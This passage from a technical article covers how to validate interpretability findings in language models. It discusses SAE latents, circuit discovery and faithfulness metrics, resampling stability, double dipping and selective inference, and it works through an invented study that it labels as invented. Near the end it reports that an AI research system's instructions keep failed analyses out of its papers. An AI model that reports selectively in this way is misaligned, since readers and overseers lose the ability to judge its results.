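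A strong and specific effect does not prove that the latent is the right unit. Suppose a model uses two orthogonal features, f and g, but an SAE learns the directions (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2. Pushing along either one moves the activation along f by 71 per cent as much as pushing along f itself. Both latents would easily beat a random latent in a test of f's predicted effect, and the researcher would notice the mixture only by also measuring g's effect. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen autoencoder, whose directions had to stay near random starting points, worked about as well as a trained one for editing facts.

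Random controls cannot settle this, because the competing explanation is another direction in the same small subspace. A more direct test would take two related latents at right angles, with directions d₁ and d₂, and push along mixtures of them,

v(θ) = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

while keeping the size of the push the same. If the predicted effect is most specific at θ = 0, that supports treating the first latent as a unit. If it is most specific at 45 degrees, the SAE has found the right subspace but divided it in the wrong place.

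## Applying the checks to circuits

Ablating a latent can show that it affects a model's output, but not how it interacts with the rest of the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as a reason for studying circuits, since many behaviours come from components that interact across layers. A circuit is a claim about those interactions, so it can be wrong in more ways than a claim about one latent.

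### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first represent the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with 80,581 edges for the language model Pythia-410M.

The next step is to choose a task and a contrast. In indirect object identification, a much-studied task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The contrast is a similar sentence without the repeated name that identifies the answer, for example one with a third name in place of the second "John". The contrast helps define the task, because a component that only detects that a name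 should come next does the same thing on both sentences and so will not appear in the circuit.

To score an edge, researchers run the model on the original sentence but let that one edge carry the value it had on the contrast. The change in the logit difference is the edge's score. This is called patching, and it takes at least one run per edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once:

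effect ≈ (activation on the contrast − activation on the original) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. The estimate would be exact only if this rate stayed constant between the two activations. A refinement called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

Researchers then average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Another method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

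### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which described a circuit of 26 heads for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, judged it by three criteria. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the circuit performs like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

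f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 3.0, the fully ablated one −1.0 and the circuit 2.6, then f = 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. Values above 1 are possible, because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still agree. Suppose head A normally supplies the answer, and head B takes over only when A is missing:

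| Removed from both | Full model | Circuit with A | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Head A | 2.8 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

Both circuits are equally faithful, but the one without B is incomplete. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2. Its circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, but a faithful circuit could still have lacked the backup heads.

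A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it could do without. Including a third head that never changes any of these numbers would make the circuit non-minimal. Testing minimality by removing one head at a time would wrongly discard B, because removing B alone leaves the score at 2.6.

### How a circuit differs from a module

A circuit's edges run from earlier components to later ones, whereas the correlations in a co-expression module have no direction. A circuit is also specific to one task and one contrast, while researchers find modules without choosing a task.

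Researchers select circuits for their causal effects, and for validation this is the most important difference from gene modules. Showing that ablating a circuit hurts task performance therefore partly repeats the selection, whereas showing that deleting a predicted regulator disrupts its module adds new evidence, because the search never used deletions. Testing a circuit on new prompts guards against edges that scored well by luck, but a new kind of intervention would be a more independent test.

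### Random circuits and formal tests

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, and each outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. This null is easy to beat because random edges seldom form an unbroken path from input to output. Random sets of heads can do just as badly. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads scored 0.28 below the intact model on one kind of label. A random set of about the same size, from the same layers, scored 0.65 below, hardly better than keeping no heads (0.69 below).

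In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built their random circuits from complete paths and made them larger than the circuit under test. Random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges were less faithful than the circuits for the "Mary" task and for a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. A random circuit of that size can still lack an edge that the task needs.

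They also devised three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the performance of the rest should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from those.

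| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into the weights | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary" task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail despite being a good approximation. One that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no difference in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The minimality failures are more clearly a fault in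 the circuits, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of those in the "Mary" circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

One of their results shows that the amount of damage can be misleading. On these two tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from the contrast sentence did more harm than replacing the whole model's. This may be because replacing all the activations amounts to an ordinary run on the contrast sentence, while replacing only some of them mixes two sentences in one run. The circuit replacement did not do more harm when they set activations to zero instead.

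### Scores that depend on the ablation method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including whether to remove nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate, and what to replace the missing activations with. No two of the earlier studies it compared made the same six choices, so their faithfulness scores were not comparable.

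Many researchers ablate only the components outside a circuit, so a head with 100 outgoing edges keeps all 100 even if only one is in the circuit. More recently, Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges, and found that keeping all of them raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Under the stricter test, circuits in their four larger models kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy when ablated activations were replaced with activations from the contrast. When they were replaced with average activations, circuit accuracy ranged from 14 to 68 per cent. A statement that a circuit is "90 per cent faithful" therefore means little without the ablation method, and a circuit that works under only one method may depend on that method's artefacts.

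### Resampling the prompts

To measure stability, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran EAP-IG on 100 resamples of each prompt set, drawn at random with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44 per cent of prompts.

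Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new prompt sets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than the individual edges are under sampling noise. But a new prompt set also introduces sampling noise, so the gap may have more to do with how they built the datasets.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half of its mean. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces variation as large as the mean effect to a tenth of that size. But many edges may lie within that margin of the cut-off, and small errors then determine which of them enter the circuit.

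Changing the settings had larger effects. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits for the greater-than task with 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but their error rates were nearly the same, at 19 and 20 per cent. On the "Mary" task, overlap fell as low as 0.071, but this is weak evidence about working circuits because those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

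Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled prompt sets.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. They delete each example with probability p, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component joins the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and the method leaves out any component whose votes are too divided. With 99.9 per cent confidence, no decision it does make would change if someone added, removed or swapped up to

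r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

examples. With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but because τ must be below 1, this requires p to be above 0.988. Each run then sees only about one example in 85, and the discovery method has to work on that.

On GPT-2, this voting cut the "Mary" circuit from 30 to 12.9 per cent of the model's edges and the greater-than circuit from 4 to 1 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. Anani and colleagues chose the settings for each language task based on the results, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Their image results need more caution. On one set of difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94 per cent and the full model 7 per cent, but each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit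 that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles, so the comparison also needs images of other classes.

Attribution graphs raise the same questions for a single prompt. They show how latents, rather than heads, influence one another and the output. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes it under many settings and scores each edge by

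s(e) = (settings that keep edge e) / (all settings)

This protects against an arbitrary threshold, but stricter thresholds mostly keep a subset of the edges that looser ones keep, so the score may largely reflect edge strength. *CIRCUS* makes no formal claim about the rate of false edges. Stability across neighbouring layers is a weaker check. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.9 between graphs built at adjacent layers, from the early middle layers onwards, but high overlap is expected because adjacent layers hold much of the same information.

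### Carrying a circuit to new prompts and models

A search for a circuit on new data can miss it even when it is still present, as Langfelder and colleagues found with gene modules. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in their copying task were. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.366, while repeated searches within one range overlapped by 0.385. Across the five models, the two overlaps never differed by more than 0.032. The low overlap between frequency ranges is therefore weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms for common and rare words.

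Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits from each frequency range on the other ranges instead of searching again. Edges that appeared for only one range improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. Edges shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used separate components for two rules, and the tests detected the separation. They conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. Even repeated searches within one range produced circuits that overlapped by less than 0.8 in all five models, so the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest would reject circuits that do the same job equally well.

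Larger changes to the prompts can reveal real differences between circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 7, neither did. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a named box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

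Rai and colleagues also showed that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all of its edges were in at least one of those circuits. A researcher who assumed that the mixture was one task could not have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness score.

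Their remedy is to group the prompts by their edge scores first and then find a circuit for each group. This is very close to biclustering, because the data form a matrix of edges by prompts, and each finding is a subset of prompts and the edges that matter for them. It also has the problems of clustering, such as having to choose the number of groups and the risk of finding groups where none exist.

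Circuits seem to keep the same general algorithm during training and across model sizes, but not the same components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm for the "Mary" task stayed the same while individual heads dropped out and others took over their roles, sometimes late in training. Larger models used more components. The claim that replicates is therefore a description of the algorithm, such as "some heads find the repeated name and others copy the remaining one". This is harder to score than a list of edges, because a loose description will fit many circuits.

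### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data might not settle which circuit is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, which makes roughly 45,500 explanations of one simple behaviour.

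As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions, so spare capacity is probably part of the cause. Language models have far more tasks to fit into their weights. But the problem also occurred in a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

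These counts depend on a weak criterion. The experiment ran each circuit as a separate network and compared only the final answers. It did not test whether the full network relied on that circuit. If a network uses two routes to an answer, each route passes this test alone, but only the two together would pass a completeness test. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail a completeness test, though nobody has shown that only one would pass.

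Removing a circuit does not show that it is the only one either. Makou and colleagues' circuits differed in many of their edges, but removing any one reduced accuracy to less than half a per cent because they all shared a core. One working circuit may be enough to predict or control a model's behaviour, but a claim that the model uses only that circuit needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Models with known circuits

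Researchers can also build a known circuit into a network and test whether a method recovers it. The two circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a network's weights, producing weights unlike those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 86 networks trained to follow known circuits. On these networks, ACDC recovered the circuits much better than two older methods that learn which parts to keep, and about as well as EAP-IG.

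MIB includes one network of this kind, trained to do the "Mary" task through a known circuit. It scores each method by the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing should give 0.5. For ordinary models, where nobody knows the circuit, MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculates the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. Here lower is better:

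| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, "Mary" task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, contrast activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than guessing at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer prompts, and that scoring edges one at a time may miss their joint effect. Using average activations made EAP far worse on GPT-2 but slightly better on the known circuit. The benchmark tests faithfulness with contrast activations, which favours methods that also use them to search for circuits. With only one known circuit, and random scores at 0.44 instead of 0.5, small differences in the middle column mean little.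 Still, the results for exact patching are a reason not to treat faithfulness as a measure of whether the edges are right.

### What the DREAM challenges did for gene networks

The closest genomic counterpart to a circuit is a gene regulatory network, which has arrows from transcription factors to the genes they control. Inferring these arrows from expression data is usually underdetermined, because many networks fit the same measurements. In 2006, biologists founded the DREAM challenges to compare methods for such problems in blind tests.

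The fifth round tested over 30 methods. According to *TIGRESS*, which describes one of the entries, teams received four expression matrices and a list of transcription factors, and submitted a ranked list of arrows for each matrix. They learned only afterwards that one matrix was simulated and that others came from *E. coli* and yeast. The organisers scored the lists against the simulated network and against arrows that earlier experiments had verified. They needed both kinds of data. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, a report on an earlier round, describes simulation as giving up realism in exchange for knowing the true network.

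No single method was best in every challenge, but combining the predictions worked consistently well. A simple way to combine them is to average each arrow's rank across methods. An arrow that three methods rank 5th, 10th and 15th then places above one that they rank 1st, 200th and 200th. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* notes that combined predictions matched the best individual methods even when they included weak entries.

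Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of Crowds for Robust Gene Network Inference*, used the combined predictions to build a network of about 1,700 edges for *E. coli*, and estimated that about half were correct. They then tested 53 new edges in the laboratory and found support for 23, or 43 per cent, which is consistent with their estimate given so few tests. Few circuit researchers could estimate what share of their edges are wrong, and fewer have tested such an estimate.

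Simulated data can also be much easier to work with than real data. *ComHub* combined the challenge entries to predict how many genes each transcription factor controls. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the truth on the simulated network, but only 0.38 on the known part of the *E. coli* network. Predicting behaviour well also did not guarantee finding the right structure. *Network topology and parameter estimation* reports a later challenge in which teams reliably predicted how three proteins would respond to new conditions, but no team found more than one of the three missing links in a companion task.

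Circuit researchers have begun to run similar competitions. MIB keeps a private test set, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Makou and colleagues gained about five percentage points of accuracy by keeping only the edges that most of their repeated searches selected. These gains are in circuit performance, and the DREAM results suggest checking separately whether the edges are right. Combining methods also helps most when they make different mistakes. The DREAM entries used a wide range of statistical approaches, whereas EAP and its variants all rely on gradients and may make the same errors.

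### No catalogue to test against

Enrichment testing has no counterpart for circuits, because there is no independent catalogue of the circuits a language model contains. DREAM's organisers, by contrast, could score predicted regulatory links against the results of years of laboratory work on *E. coli*.

Researchers do recognise some recurring parts of circuits. In Makou and colleagues' circuits, 85 to 100 per cent of the known copying mechanism appeared under all five conditions. In this mechanism, one kind of head marks the preceding token and another copies what followed it. Researchers identified these kinds of head through similar interventions on similar tasks, so the agreement is closer to testing gene groups against a list that itself came from expression data than to an independent enrichment test. Researchers also have no agreed list of head types, so they can't tell how many types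 a circuit could have matched.

Written explanations of circuits are even harder to check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether the descriptions of their roles are correct. It uses the InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, to build a benchmark for descriptions. This benchmark can show whether an explainer is reliable on artificial networks. For a circuit in an ordinary language model, the researcher has to derive a new prediction from the description, such as which wrong name the model will give after a particular edit, and then test it by making the edit.

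## Combining the checks in one validation study

A researcher who applies several checks to one group must first decide which data each check may use. Choosing a group and then testing it on the same data is called double dipping. If a program chose the group because its members correlate, the group will pass a correlation test on those data whether or not its members are related.

Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated genes in 10 samples, picks one gene, and groups it with the 20 genes that correlate with it most strongly. By chance alone, all 20 correlations will be about 0.65 or more, which is significant at the 0.05 level. In 10 new samples, only about one of the 20 would be significant.

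### Clusters cut from noise

Clustering has the same effect on samples. If you draw 100 random numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at the median, the two halves average about 0.8 and −0.8. An ordinary t-test comparing the halves gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, although there is only one population.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same behavior in real data. They used a standard program to divide 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters of 64, 428 and 108 cells. An ordinary test found a difference between every pair of clusters, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

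The error is largest when the real signal is weakest. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated data, clustered them, and calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. With no real signal, only 37 per cent of the intervals contained the true difference. This rose to 86 per cent with a medium signal and 91 per cent with a strong one. Statisticians have warned about double dipping since at least the 1940s, but Neufeld, Perry and Witten still found it in the clustering tutorial for Seurat, a popular program for single-cell data.

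### Remedies from genomics

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means finding the group in one part of the data and testing it in the rest. This works for a list of genes, because the same genes can be measured in new samples. It fails for clusters of cells, because new cells have no cluster labels. In the bell-curve example, a researcher could learn the cut from the first 100 numbers and use it to sort 100 new ones. The new halves would again differ by about 1.6, because the researcher sorted them by the same values being tested. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where they assigned each new point to a cluster based on its nearest neighbours.

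Their own remedy is selective inference, which uses all the data but changes the p-value. Let d be the distance between the averages of two clusters. The method moves the two clusters closer together or further apart, leaves everything else in the data fixed, and works out at which distances the program would still return the same clusters. If S is the set of those distances, the p-value is

p = P(φ ≥ d, given that φ is in S)

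where φ is the distance that chance would produce if the clusters had the same true average. Suppose that d is 4 and that the program returns these clusters at any distance above 2.8. If chance produces a distance of at least 4 with probability 0.0005 and one of at least 2.8 with probability 0.002, the ordinary p-value is 0.0005 but the selective one is 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25.

For the three clusters of memory T cells, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed three real cell types, all selective p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. But the method can miss real differences when d is close to the edge of S. In penguin data, it found no significant difference between the clusters in three pairs, even though the clusters in each pair contained different species. It also assumes normally distributed noise with known variance, and statisticians have to work out S separately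 for each clustering method. *Selective Inference for Latent Block Models* (2020) does this for biclusters that form a regular grid, but many biclustering programs produce biclusters that don't.

Data thinning splits every measurement instead of splitting the samples. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general method. If a cell has 10 RNA molecules from a gene, the researcher tosses a coin for each one, which might put 6 in the first part and 4 in the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent. Every cell appears in both parts, so the researcher can cluster the cells on the first part and test the same clusters on the second.

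Measurements with bell-shaped noise can also be thinned, but only if the researcher knows the variance of the noise. With an even split, the covariance between the parts is

(true variance − assumed variance) / 4

If the true variance is 4 and the researcher assumes 1, the two parts have a covariance of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.6. The second part then shares much of the noise that shaped the clusters, so testing the clusters on it is double dipping again.

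Neufeld, Perry and Witten compared the remedies on blood cells of known types. Among 1,000 cells of one type, thinning still gave too many low p-values, though fewer than double dipping. Selective inference did better, but small changes in how they prepared the data made its results much worse. With two real cell types, double dipping marked 800 of 1,000 genes as differing between the types, while the other methods marked between 644 and 714, most of them among the same 800.

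### What fresh inputs can and cannot fix

A network researcher can usually get as many new inputs as needed, so sample splitting is enough for a claim about a fixed list of latents, such as the claim that they fire together. Thinning would not help, because a network produces the same activations each time it processes a given input, so there is no measurement noise to divide.

If a researcher sorts passages into clusters by their activations and then tests whether activations differ between the clusters, the test is circular. Using new passages does not fix this, because they also have to be sorted by their activations. Sorting prompts by their edge scores, as Rai and colleagues do for circuits, has the same problem if the researcher then tests whether edge scores differ between the groups. The researcher can avoid this by testing something that played no part in the sorting, such as labels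 written by people.

Fresh inputs also don't reduce the number of tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers a search for sentiment-related latents among 32,000. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies that keep the correlations between latents but carry no extra information about the sentiment labels. A latent counts as relevant only if it is clearly more strongly related to the labels than its copy is. About 25 per cent of the highly active latents passed. The paper treats the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlation, but some may have real effects too weak to detect.

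### A study with separate data for each step

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) combines several of these precautions. It trained SAEs on two layers in each of two small Pythia models and split the text, using 60 per cent to train the SAEs, 20 per cent to name latents and 20 per cent for ablation. Each latent's name was the next token most enriched where the latent fired. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per layer passed the enrichment threshold, and the study tested the 150 most enriched in each layer.

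A latent's name passed the ablation test if removing the latent harmed predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents that could be tested, 45 per cent passed, compared with only 0.5 per cent of control latents with similar activity. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the names failed.

Another 191 latents could not be tested because their tokens were too rare in the last part of the text. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which had appeared 140 times in a single article. If all the untestable latents count as failures, the success rate falls to 31 per cent.

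As a positive control, the study also removed directions chosen for their influence on the named token, whose effects the test ought to detect. In the smaller model, it detected 90 per cent of them. In one layer of the larger model, 93 per cent of the removals harmed the named token less than other tokens, so a latent's failure in that layer is little evidence against it.

The researchers set their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls and listed the changes they made afterwards, including the three-way split. In that run, 46 per cent of latents and 7 per cent of controls were supported, so the later numbers come from a plan revised in light of earlier results.

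### An invented study of one group

The study below is invented, including all its numbers. It adds retraining and a second corpus to the steps above.

A researcher has an SAE with 16,384 latents and 50,000 web documents not used to train it. The researcher uses 20,000 documents to search for groups of latents, 10,000 to choose a concept for each group, 10,000 to confirm the results and 10,000 for ablation. The researcher fixes all the thresholds before the search. The search returns 80 groups, and the study includes all of them. This example follows one group of 12 latents that fire mostly on passages about doses of medicine.

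**Correlation in new documents.** The 12 latents have an average correlation of 0.31 in the search documents and 0.24 in the confirmation documents. Some drop would be expected from double dipping. For comparison, 9,999 random groups of 12 latents with similar firing rates have an average correlation of 0.02, and none reaches 0.24, so p = 1/10,000 = 0.0001. Correcting for 80 groups gives 80 × 0.0001 = 0.008. With only 999 random groups, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 80 × 0.001 = 0.08, and no group could have passed.

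To check whether the groups match known concepts, the researcher uses labels for 200 concepts. Testing every concept on each of the 80 groups would take 16,000 tests, so the researcher chooses the best concept for each group on separate documents and runs only 80 tests on the confirmation set. For the group matched to "dose", the researcher counts the group as active in a document if at least 6 of its latents fire there. It is active in 250 confirmation documents, and 180 of these are among the 300 labelled "dose". Precision is therefore 0.72, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.65.

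We would expect 7.5 dose documents by chance, and the group has 24 times that many. But a group that responded to medicine in general would also look enriched by this comparison. The group is active in 230 of the 1,000 medical documents, which include all 300 about doses. Among these 230, we would expect 69 dose documents by chance, so the enrichment is only 2.6 times. With these numbers, the enrichment is still highly significant after correction for 80 tests.

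**Retraining.** The researcher trains 20 more SAEs, each with a new seed and different text. The group counts as recurring if at least 9 of its 12 latents have a match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and the matches fire together. The group recurs in 17 of the 20 runs, a reappearance probability of 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.97). If each latent had an independent 60 per cent chance of having a match, an arbitrary group of 12 would have at least 9 matches in about 23 per cent of runs, or 4 to 5 of the 20.

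In a second corpus, a collection of books, the group's density score is 16.4 and its connectivity score is 5.8, so Zsummary is 11.1. Within medical books alone, Zsummary is 4.3. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the difference between medical and other books, but some of the pattern remains among the medical books.

**Ablation.** Of the 80 groups, 24 pass the first four checks and are ablated. The ablation documents are new, so the multiple-testing correction needs to cover only these 24 groups. Removing the dose group raises the prediction loss by 0.050 on dose tokens and 0.020 on other tokens in the same documents, a difference of 0.030. To test whether this effect is specific to the dose group, the researcher also removes each of 999 control groups that are equally active in medical text but have other labels. Their average difference is 0.024, and 209 of them reach at least 0.030,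 so p = 210/1,000 = 0.21 and the dose group fails even before correction.

| Check | Threshold fixed in advance | Baseline | Dose group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in new documents | Corrected p below 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.24 (corrected p = 0.008) | Pass |
| Concept | F1 of at least 0.5, and significant among medical documents | 69 dose documents | 180 dose documents, F1 = 0.65 | Pass |
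| Retraining | At least 16 of 20 runs | 4 to 5 runs | 17 runs | Pass |
| Second corpus | Zsummary above 10, and above 2 within medical books | About 0 | 11.1 and 4.3 | Pass |
| Ablation | Corrected p below 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.030 (uncorrected p = 0.21) | Fail |

A positive control suggests that the ablation test works. Removing a direction chosen for its influence on dose tokens has a larger specific effect than any of the 999 controls. The most likely explanation for the failure is that almost any disturbance to the model's handling of medical text worsens its dose predictions.

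The researcher can claim to have found a reproducible set of latents that fire together on passages about doses, but not that the model relies on them specifically to predict doses. Passing the other four checks cannot make up for the failed one, because none of the four measured an effect on the output. The researcher also cannot keep trying new control groups on the same documents until the latents pass, since that would be double dipping again.

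### Reading mixed results

Most groups will probably pass some checks and fail others. Which ones they fail suggests what to test next.

| Result | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but unlabelled | The concept is missing from the labels; the group follows formatting or word frequency; the method divides structureless data the same way every time | Score a written description on new text that includes near misses; repeat the search on a network with random weights |
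| Labelled but unstable | Several sets of latents describe the same subspace equally well; the label was the best of many chance matches | Compare subspaces between runs; test the label again on new documents |
| Replicated but without causal effect | Both corpora have a similar mix of subjects; other components can do the same job; the test measured the wrong output | Repeat within one subject; remove likely backups together with the group; run a positive control |
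| Causal but no better than random | The edit does general damage; the chosen output is sensitive to any edit; the controls contribute to the same behaviour | Use smaller edits; measure more outputs; draw controls from several subjects |

The invented dose group belongs in the last row. Amplifying it where it is normally inactive would be a reasonable next test, because amplification and ablation can give different results. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, amplification supported 100 of the 222 latents that had failed the ablation test. However, the amplification test had no matched controls, so some of those successes may be due to general effects. Allowing a latent to pass either test also makes false positives more likely.

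### What to report

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or general. Readers therefore need enough detail to apply their own standards. MIAME is a reporting standard for gene-expression experiments. *Subtyping of common complex diseases and disorders by integrating heterogeneous data* proposes a similar standard for clustering studies, because they often don't report how the number of clusters was chosen or how certain each member's cluster assignment is.

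A report on groups of latents should state:

- All the groups the search found, and not only the best. For the invented study, that means 80 groups, of which 24 went on to ablation.
- How many groups, concepts and settings the researcher tested, and which of these tests the correction covers.
- Which run of the search and which SAE the researcher chose, and why. If the researcher chose a run for its enrichment score, that score needs measuring again on new data.
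- How the baselines were built, what they were matched for and how they scored. One of them should be a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found that this comparison removed some false discoveries from probing studies and made the remaining effects much smaller.
- Every failure, including groups that could not be tested, positive controls that did not work and changes made after seeing results.

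Researchers have a strong incentive to leave out failures. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes how journals' preference for positive results pushed gene-expression researchers to find significant results. Automated research can also omit failures. The instructions for *OmniScientist* (2026), an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers, require it to count every statistical test and correct for that number, but also to keep failed analyses out of the paper. Readers would then see a correction for tests whose results they cannot inspect. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) sets a better example by listing its planned analyses with their outcomes, and separately listing those added later.
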